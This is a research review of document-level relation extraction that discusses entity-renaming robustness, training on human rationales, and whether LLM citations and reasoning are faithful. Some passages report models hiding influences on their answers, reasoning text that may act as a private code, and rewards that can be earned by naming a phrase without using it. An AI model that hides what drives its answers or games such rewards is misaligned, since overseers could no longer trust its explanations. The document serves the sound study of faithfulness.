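Meng and colleagues used no human rationales. For every training document, they made a copy with new names of the same types and kept the relation labels. Connecting "Westlife" with "performer" doesn't help a model on a copy about another band, so the copies encourage it to learn from the wording that both versions share.

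Their method, called entity variation robust training, also penalises the model for treating the two versions differently. Let $z$ be the model's vector for an entity pair and $P_r$ its probability for relation $r$, with hats for the renamed copy. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + L_{\text{renamed}} + \alpha \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_r D(P_r, \hat{P}_r)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary relation losses on each version, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two consistency terms. The third term grows with the distance between the vectors. In the fourth, $D$ is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probabilities comes to

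$$D(P, \hat{P}) = (P - \hat{P}) \ln \frac{P(1-\hat{P})}{\hat{P}(1-P)}$$

If the model gives "performer" a probability of 0.9 in the original and 0.5 in the copy, $D$ is 0.88. $D$ is 0 if the probabilities are equal, even if both are wrong, so the method also needs the ordinary losses.

The next table gives relation F1 for NCRL with a RoBERTa encoder, the strongest of the six models they trained this way.

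| Test documents | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| DocRED | 63.9 | 62.2 |
| DocRED, renamed | 49.9 | 57.8 |
| Re-DocRED | 79.3 | 77.5 |
| Re-DocRED, renamed | 57.0 | 68.9 |

Across all six models, F1 rose by 7.5 to 12.3 points on renamed documents and fell by 0.8 to 1.8 points on the originals. Some of the loss on the originals may be harmless, because a model that relies less on names will no longer predict labels that the text does not support.

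Most of the gain came from the renamed copies. For NCRL with BERT on renamed Re-DocRED documents, adding only the loss on the copies raised F1 from 51.2 to 62.1, and the full method reached 62.8. Meng and colleagues used different names in the training copies and the test documents, so the model could not have memorised the test names. But the same procedure produced both sets by combining names at random, so some of the improvement could come from adapting to odd combinations, such as Lyon being the capital of Peru. Real articles about obscure people and places would be a harder test of generalisation.

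The training also raised NCRL's MAP, which measures agreement with human evidence words, at every ranking length tested. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign of better understanding and reasoning. A simpler explanation is that training moved the names of the entity pair down the ranking. The human-marked words seem to exclude those names, so they would move up even if their influence had not changed. Less reliance on names is still an improvement. Masking the evidence words and counting the changed predictions would show whether the retrained model also depends more on the text.

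The same idea helped language models slightly. Meng and colleagues added a renamed copy of each example document to the prompt and told the model to base its answers on the context instead of the names. With three examples, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 rose from 23.1 to 25.1 on renamed documents and from 32.4 to 34.3 on the originals.

### Did human evidence make EIDER robust?

Chen and colleagues based their recommendation partly on EIDER, which predicts evidence sentences and then runs its relation model again on those sentences. Of the models they compared, they credited only EIDER with learning from human evidence, and it did well on several robustness tests. They concluded that human rationales are essential to the task.

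A comparison with SSAN undermines this conclusion. In *Entity Structure Within and Throughout*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained SSAN on relation labels, without a training loss for evidence. All three models in the table use RoBERTa, and the scores are relation F1.

| Model | Validation | Names masked | Names shuffled | Labels from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP | 63.2 | 27.3 | 17.5 | 42.1 |
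| SSAN | 62.1 | 35.4 | 22.7 | 48.7 |
| EIDER | 64.3 | 35.5 | 23.0 | 50.0 |

EIDER leads SSAN by only 0.04 points before rounding when the names are masked, and by 0.3 points when they are shuffled. On the 96 documents that experts labelled from scratch, it leads by about 1.2 points, which is less than its lead on the ordinary validation set. Human evidence was not necessary to make these two models more robust than ATLOP.

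SSAN's design may partly explain its score on masked names. It adds each entity's type to the word vectors, along with information about which mentions refer to the same entity. Its attention also depends on whether two mentions share a sentence or an entity. If Chen and colleagues left these inputs in place when they masked the names, SSAN's inputs would still show that a hidden name belonged to a city and where else that city appeared.

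EIDER's advantage over ATLOP, on which it is based, could come from its evidence training or from its second pass. On ordinary documents, a second pass over sentences chosen by simple rules helped ATLOP about as much. Repeating the robustness tests on that version of ATLOP would help show which explains the advantage. Scores on the relabelled documents are also hard to interpret, because the new labels include many more relations than DocRED's. A model that outputs more relations will tend to score better on them, whatever it bases its answers on.

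The earlier test that masked the evidence words is more relevant to whether EIDER uses human evidence. In that test, EIDER was no more sensitive to the masking than ATLOP was.

### Better agreement has not reliably improved generalisation

Early results on text classification were encouraging. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two classifiers of film reviews, one of which learned its sentence weights from human rationales. Judges preferred that classifier's explanations for 43% of reviews and the other's for 20%, and considered them equal for the rest. The classifier trained on rationales was 90.0% accurate and the other 88.5%, a difference of three reviews out of 200.

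Strout and colleagues also noticed that when both classifiers were wrong, the one trained on rationales tended to select sentences that supported the wrong answer, while the other selected more sentences that supported the right one. They looked at too few cases to be sure. If the pattern holds, training on rationales could make mistakes harder for a reader to catch.

Later work shows that attention can be trained to match human marks without a corresponding change in what the model uses. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one set of attention weights in a BERT model to match the words people had marked. Overlap with those words was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for an ordinary BERT model, but F1 was almost the same, at 0.682 compared with 0.674. Comprehensiveness was slightly lower,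 at 0.417 compared with 0.447, so deleting the highlighted words weakened the prediction no more than it did in the ordinary model, though sufficiency improved.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested more directly whether models use the marked words. They trained a classifier of short film reviews to attend to words that people would consider relevant, then checked it with attribution methods not used in the training. They scored agreement with the marks on a scale where a random ranking gets 50 and a perfect one gets 100. Agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for the trained attention but stayed at about 51 and 58 for two other methods. The model had apparently changed its last layer to reduce the loss, while the earlier layers worked much as before.

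This classifier nevertheless did slightly better on other kinds of reviews. On long film reviews, its average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 over 15 runs, mainly because fewer runs generalised badly. But the models that agreed most with people did not generalise best. When Ferreira and colleagues used a stricter method that forced the whole model to rely on the marked words, the other attribution methods agreed with people much more, but F1 fell to 89.6 on long film reviews and also fell on every other test set. The experiment covers one model and one task, and a rule derived the marks from ratings of individual phrases, so the marks may have left out useful words.

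Tang and colleagues' results are better in this respect, because their training changed more than the attention. Evidence F1, measured with LIME, rose from 54.0 to 70.8, and LIME does not use attention weights. The entropy loss may explain the difference, or it may be easier to change which sentences a model uses than which words.

The benefits also vary between models. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the attention of four small language models on 14 versions of text classification tasks. Average performance improved on six to eight of them, depending on the model. In the most promising result, BERT's F1 for recognising arguments rose by 14% on topics absent from the training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The other three models did not benefit on new topics. Kamp and colleagues also found that a rationale's sufficiency did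 not predict whether training on it would help.

When training on human-marked evidence helps, more ordinary training data may help as much. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) found that adding rationales to full medical reports made models focus more on the words experts had marked, but adding more labelled reports instead had a statistically similar effect.

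Results for larger language models, which can learn from written explanations, are mixed as well. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that training on rationales improved performance on unseen tasks more than training on labels alone, especially for smaller models. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found such benefits to be inconsistent. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. Even the strongest agreed with human reasons less than 40% of the time, and training on human reasons improved the judges' performance on benchmarks. This result supports training on human rationales, but judging answers is a very different task from extracting relations.

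The recent work closest to relation extraction gets its rationales from the model itself. In *The Answer Lies Within* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a language model is given an example of a relation and must decide whether a second sentence expresses the same one. A typical mistake is to match "Gadahn is also known as Azzam al-Amriki" with "Arcandor was known as Karstadt" because both contain "known as", although the relation applies only to people. Guo and colleagues collected phrases that express relations from the model's explanations of its correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with a bonus for using those phrases in the explanation.

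On relations not in the training data, F1 rose from 24.7 to 48.1 on one dataset, and people rated the explanations 54% higher. The F1 gain includes the effect of rewarding correct answers, so it does not measure what the phrases contributed. The bonus depends only on the wording of the explanation, so a model can earn it by mentioning the right phrase, whether or not that phrase affected its answer.

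## Evidence cited by large language models

A general language model can list the relations in a document and cite evidence for each one without any training on DocRED. Given the orchestra article, it might answer that Riddarhuset is in Sweden and cite sentences 1 and 4, as the annotators did. But the citation is also generated text, and a model that writes its answer first can then cite sentences that fit the answer, regardless of how it reached it. Asking for the evidence first does not rule this out, because the model has processed both names before it writes anything.

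DocRED's annotators started from a proposed relation and looked for sentences that supported it. A language model that does the same could closely match the annotators' choices without having used those sentences to find the relation.

### Scores on DocRED and Re-DocRED

The simplest way to use a language model for this task is to prompt it with the document, the relation types and a few solved examples. In *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, GPT-5.2 with five examples reached an F1 of 29.8 on DocRED and 28.6 on Re-DocRED. These appear to be the newest published scores, although GPT-5.2 is well behind the best current models.

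Scores for prompted models vary widely between studies. Meng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo three examples and measured an F1 of 32.4 on Re-DocRED. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM with Relation Classifier for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, also gave it three examples but measured an F1 of only 10.7 on 100 DocRED documents. Differences in the prompts and scoring rules probably explain much of the gap, though the datasets also differ.

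Fine-tuning helps, but much of the difficulty comes from the large majority of entity pairs, which have no labelled relation. When Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B to label every pair, it found only 27% of the relations. They then added a small classifier, built on ATLOP's context vector, to discard pairs that looked unrelated, and the language model labelled only the rest. Test F1 rose from 38.7 to 60.5.

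*Relation as a Prior* (Pi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a fine-tuned language model for the filtering too, and then used it to match entities to each relation it found. Without the filter, F1 on DocRED fell by about 21 points.

| System | Year | DocRED | Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREEAM with RoBERTa-large | 2023 | 67.5 | 80.7 |
| Small classifier, then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B | 2024 | 60.5 | 74.6 |
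| Fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B for both steps | 2025 | 48.3 | 54.8 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B alone | 2024 | 38.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.2, five examples | 2026 | 29.8 | 28.6 |

The GPT-5.2 scores come from different documents and stricter scoring rules, so its distance from the other systems is only approximate.

Language models have done better on a related task, finding relations between entities that appear in different documents. *HCRE* (2026) arranges the relation types in a tree, so the model chooses among a few options at each level and then checks its choice. It beat the best system based on a small encoder by 2.4 and 5.5 points on two versions of F1.

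Adding a small classifier also makes it harder to tell what evidence a prediction relies on. The classifier predicts whether a pair of entities is related, and the language model only names the relation. The language model's output therefore can't reveal whether the classifier accepted the pair because the names were familiar.

### Why a low F1 does not mean poor reading

In one of its first passes over 998 documents, GPT-5.2 output 15,825 relations, of which 7,302 were among the 34,631 in Re-DocRED, giving a precision of 46% and a recall of 21%. About 8% of the output counted as wrong because the scoring program could not match it to a new, valid relation between listed entities, often due to how the model had written a name. On DWIE, a dataset with nearly complete labels, GPT-5.2 scored 67.1.

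Some of the other errors are matters of convention. Pi and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "country" where the label is "country of citizenship" and gets no credit. Li, Chen and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 86.8 when they gave it only entity pairs that have a relation. Naming a relation is apparently much easier for this model than predicting which pairs the annotators labelled.

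A system fine-tuned on thousands of DocRED documents can learn the annotators' conventions and any shortcuts in the labels, while a model prompted with five examples learns little about either. Therefore, neither the prompted model's higher error rate nor its better general reading ability shows how much it relies on names.

The task is even harder when the model has to find the entities itself. *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025) tested this on Re-DocRED and measured an F1 of 3.0. The system found only 26% of the entity mentions, so it could not extract most relations, regardless of how it used evidence.

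### The missing evidence scores

A non-exhaustive search of research preprints found no study that scores a current language model against DocRED's evidence sentences or the evidence words in DocRED-HWE. Yao and colleagues proposed evidence prediction as a task in 2019, but the published scores the search found are for recurrent networks and fine-tuned encoders.

A study comparing the sentences a large language model cites with the evidence people marked would be easy to run, since the model can output sentence numbers directly. But ordinary evidence F1 would be a poor measure, because a model with a relation F1 near 30 would score low even if it cited perfect evidence for every relation it got right. A fairer test would give the model the correct relations, or score its evidence only where its relation is correct. DocRED's evidence annotations have also been public since 2019, so a model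 may have seen them in training.

*When Does Consistency Pay Off?* tested whether writing out the reasoning improves the extracted relations. Doing so lowered GPT-5.2's F1 from 29.8 to 26.5 on DocRED and from 28.6 to 24.6 on Re-DocRED. In a similar pair of runs that both reminded the model of logical rules, the run with reasoning produced about 31% fewer relations. On Re-DocRED, its precision was higher (52% versus 47%) but its recall was lower (16% versus 21%). Having to explain each relation may have led the model to omit relations it could not easily justify, or the longer answers may have left less room for relations.

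The same work trained a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on explanations of the evidence written by a larger model that was given each document and its correct relations. On DocRED, training on the relations alone gave an F1 7.5 points higher than training on the full explanations, which included a check for logical consistency. Removing that check improved the results, but training without any explanations still worked best.

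### Quoted words compared with human words

The most detailed comparison between the evidence that language models cite and the evidence people mark comes from text classification, not relation extraction. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, used three tasks:

- deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, in English, Danish and Italian;
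- deciding whether a news article contains a particular sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime;
- deciding whether passages from Wikipedia support or refute a claim about the climate.

Brandl and Eberle tested Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the first two tasks, a model classified the text and, if it was right, picked out the words that supported its answer as its self-explanation. The weights of all four models are public, so Brandl and Eberle could also compute attributions. They used the gradient multiplied by the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

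Agreement with people depended heavily on the task. On English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, and was higher for overtime and violence, which have obvious keywords such as "hours", than for the abuse of vulnerable workers. On climate claims, it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but kappa between the human annotators was only 0.36.

DocRED articles are about ten times as long as the film review sentences and similar in length to the climate passages. Their evidence is also often spread over several sentences. The film review figures are therefore probably too optimistic for relation extraction.

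### What the masking test measured

Brandl and Eberle then tested faithfulness on the film reviews and news articles. They masked the selected words a few at a time and tracked the difference between the model's probabilities for the correct answer and the alternative. A steep early fall in this difference suggests that the words mattered to the prediction.

The words the model cited produced a fall at least as steep as the words people marked did, especially over the first 5% to 10% of the text. The attributed words generally produced a slower fall than the model's self-explanations. By this measure, self-explanations can be more faithful than human rationales. This is plausible because people mark words that justify the answer to them, and a model may have learned to use others.

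The order of masking favoured the self-explanations and the human rationales over the attributions. The words in the self-explanations and rationales were unranked, so Brandl and Eberle masked first whichever words reduced the probability difference most. Suppose a model cites ten words and only one of them affects its answer. This procedure masks that word first, so the curve drops immediately. In random order, the word would come up after five or six steps on average. When Brandl and Eberle masked the self-explanations in random order, the early dip disappeared.

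The steep curve therefore shows that a self-explanation contains some influential words, but not that the model can identify them. An attribution method has to order the words correctly without the search procedure. Comparing human and model rationales is fairer because the same search is applied to both, although a longer rationale gives it more words to choose from. Running the search on random selections of the same length would show how much of the curve's fall comes from the search itself.

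The attribution methods often gave the highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the model's input. In news articles, they also highlighted publishers' names such as "Reuters" and "CNN", along with dates and fragments of web addresses. Chen and colleagues had similarly found names, full stops and special markers at the top of their lists for relation models.

Brandl and Eberle point out that a language model needs formatting tokens for internal processing, so a high attribution score for one may be correct without revealing anything about the evidence. A high score for a publisher's name is harder to interpret. The model could be using the name as a shortcut, if it associates certain outlets with certain stories, or the attribution method could be wrong.

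In these two tasks, they asked for self-explanations only when the model answered correctly, so the results do not show what a model cites when it is wrong.

### Explanations of wrong answers

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's correct and incorrect answers on more than 100,000 film reviews, news items and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. The model classified each text and explained its answer. A much simpler classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, supplied lists of words that counted for and against its own prediction.

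DeepSeek-R1's explanations included more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones when its answer was right, and substantially more contradicting words when it was wrong. Patil suggests that misleading cues in the text lead the model to the wrong answer and then appear in its explanation.

The same asymmetry would also appear if explanations always cited words in favour of the answer given, whatever had produced that answer. For example, if the simple classifier correctly calls a review negative and DeepSeek-R1 calls it positive, the word "wonderful" counts as contradicting evidence because it contradicts the simple classifier's prediction, but it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer.

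An experiment on the news items also suggests that the model relied little on the supporting words. Its accuracy was 84.8% when Patil deleted them and 85.4% when he deleted random words. Deleting contradicting words raised it to 87.7%. Patil therefore presents the study as a comparison with outside evidence, not as a direct test of faithfulness.

### Using explanations to catch mistakes

Even an unfaithful explanation can help to detect an error if explanations of wrong answers look different from those of correct ones. *Enhancing Relation Extraction via Supervised Rationale Verification and Feedback* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to relations within single sentences. In one of its examples, "data is derived from a study", the study is the origin of the data. A language model may label the pair as a product and its producer because it associates data with being produced.

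Their system trains a small checking model and uses it as follows:

1. The language model sees a training sentence with its correct label and explains the label. The explanation counts as good if it leads the language model back to that label.
2. The language model labels the same sentence after seeing examples of other relations, which can mislead it. If it answers wrongly, its explanation counts as bad.
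3. The checking model learns to represent explanations as vectors, with good and bad ones far apart.
4. For a new sentence, the checking model compares the explanation with stored ones for the same predicted relation. If the closest match is a bad one, the language model tries again, using examples on which it had made similar mistakes.

Across 12 combinations of dataset and number of labelled examples, the average score rose from 31.6 to 42.3 when the initial examples were random, and from 43.4 to 49.9 when they resembled the sentence in question. Asking the language model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered both averages slightly.

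This process uses no human rationales. The good explanations come from a model that already had the answer, so the checking model learns which explanations tend to accompany correct labels. If the language model guessed correctly from two names and then wrote a sensible justification, the explanation would probably pass. The method could therefore reduce errors without making explanations more faithful. Part of the gain may also come from the better examples in the second attempt.

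### Reasoning text as working memory

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. For Riddarhuset, a model might write that the building is in Stockholm, that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden and that the country is therefore Sweden. Because this reasoning precedes the answer and can improve it, it seems a better record of the model's process than a justification added afterwards.

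Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that a model's written reasoning is not an explanation of how it reached its answer. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The words on the board let the person continue, but they need not record every calculation and may be in a private code.

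In a second example, a program computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, using the earlier numbers to work out each new one. The program needs the earlier numbers, but a reader can't tell its formula from them. Another program could store 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, subtract 10 whenever it reads a number, and work just as well, but anyone who took its stored numbers at face value would misunderstand it.

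The analogy shows that useful reasoning text can be unfaithful, but not how often it is. As evidence of how often, Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, ignored details of their own reasoning, or learned to give correct answers after irrelevant text. Their conclusion that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation is broader than these findings require. Goldberg, one of Levy's co-authors, and Jacovi had argued in 2020 that faithfulness is a matter of degree. That earlier view fits better with the finding in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that explanations help to predict a model's behaviour.

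An experimenter can test whether a model's answer depends on a reasoning step by editing that step. If the experimenter changes "Stockholm" to "Oslo" in the reasoning about Riddarhuset and the model still answers "Sweden", the answer did not depend on that step as written. Even if the answer changes to "Norway", the model might have drawn the original step from its memory of the building rather than from sentence 4. To find out whether the step came from the document, the experimenter has to edit the document as well.

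### Training for faithful explanations

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for disclosing what influenced them. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model, asked why, answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The experimenters then insert "secretly" before "stayed late". The explanation should mention the new word only if the answer changes, for example to say that Jordan wants to take credit. An explanation earns a reward of 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it.

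The measure of success was the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The test data had equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions, so a model that always or never mentioned the word would score 0. For inserted words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. If explanations mention the word half the time, a correlation of 0.536 means they correctly mention or omit it in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

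A model can learn to detect an influence on its answer without disclosing it. Training the models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer gave correlations of 0.537 and 0.552, but these models did not mention the influential words when they explained their answers.

Part of the improvement may come from the models' answers shifting to fit outdated labels, because Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential before training and did not update those labels afterward. They also did not measure whether the models became worse at the tasks themselves. The skill transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. Llama, trained on inserted words, reached a correlation of only 0.178 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen3 showed no such transfer.

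For relation extraction, the reward would need a different rule. An experimenter could rename Riddarhuset and see whether the relation disappears, but almost any explanation of a relation mentions both entities, so the mention would not show whether the model had used the name to follow the text or had recognised it from training. A faithful explanation would have to state that the model already associated the building with Sweden.

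### Tests that work without access to the model's weights

Companies often offer their models only as a service, so outside researchers can change the input and read the output but cannot compute gradients. Several of the earlier tests require only this level of access.

| Test | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|
| Mask or reword the evidence | Yes |
| Rename the entities | Yes |
| Keep only the cited sentences | Yes |
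| Measure the fall in probability | Only if the provider returns probabilities |
| LIME | Yes, but it needs many runs |
| Gradients and attention weights | No |

Renaming tests have already shown that GPT-4 Turbo finds fewer relations when familiar names are replaced. Masking the evidence words in DocRED-HWE would be just as practical. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* reports that one pass of GPT-5.2 over 200 DWIE documents cost $2.16, or about one cent per document. At that price, a separate masked copy for each of DocRED-HWE's 7,342 relations would cost about $80. LIME, with 1,000 altered copies of each of the 699 documents, would cost around $7,500.

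The masking test needs two adjustments. The first is to the mask, because most general language models, unlike BERT, were not trained on text with mask tokens. Rewriting the sentence without the crucial statement, as Andrew did with clinical notes, avoids this problem.

The second adjustment controls for random variation. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and researchers could not reduce this randomness through the service that provides GPT-5.2. For example, if 10% of relations disappeared when the model reread the unchanged document and 15% disappeared after the evidence was removed, only about five percentage points would be due to the missing evidence.

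Researchers can still use gradients with open-weight models, as Brandl and Eberle did, but the results may not hold for closed models. Kappa or F1 would work for comparing the evidence a closed model quotes with the words people cite, but MAP would not, because the words in a quotation aren't ranked.

A citation allows a further check that an encoder's relation score does not. If an experimenter removes "the capital of Sweden" from the orchestra article, a language model will probably still place Riddarhuset in Sweden, because it learned in training that Stockholm is there. It could then cite only the sentence that places the building in Stockholm and state that the country comes from background knowledge. If it still cited sentence 1 as proof of the country, a reader could tell from the text alone that the citation was wrong.
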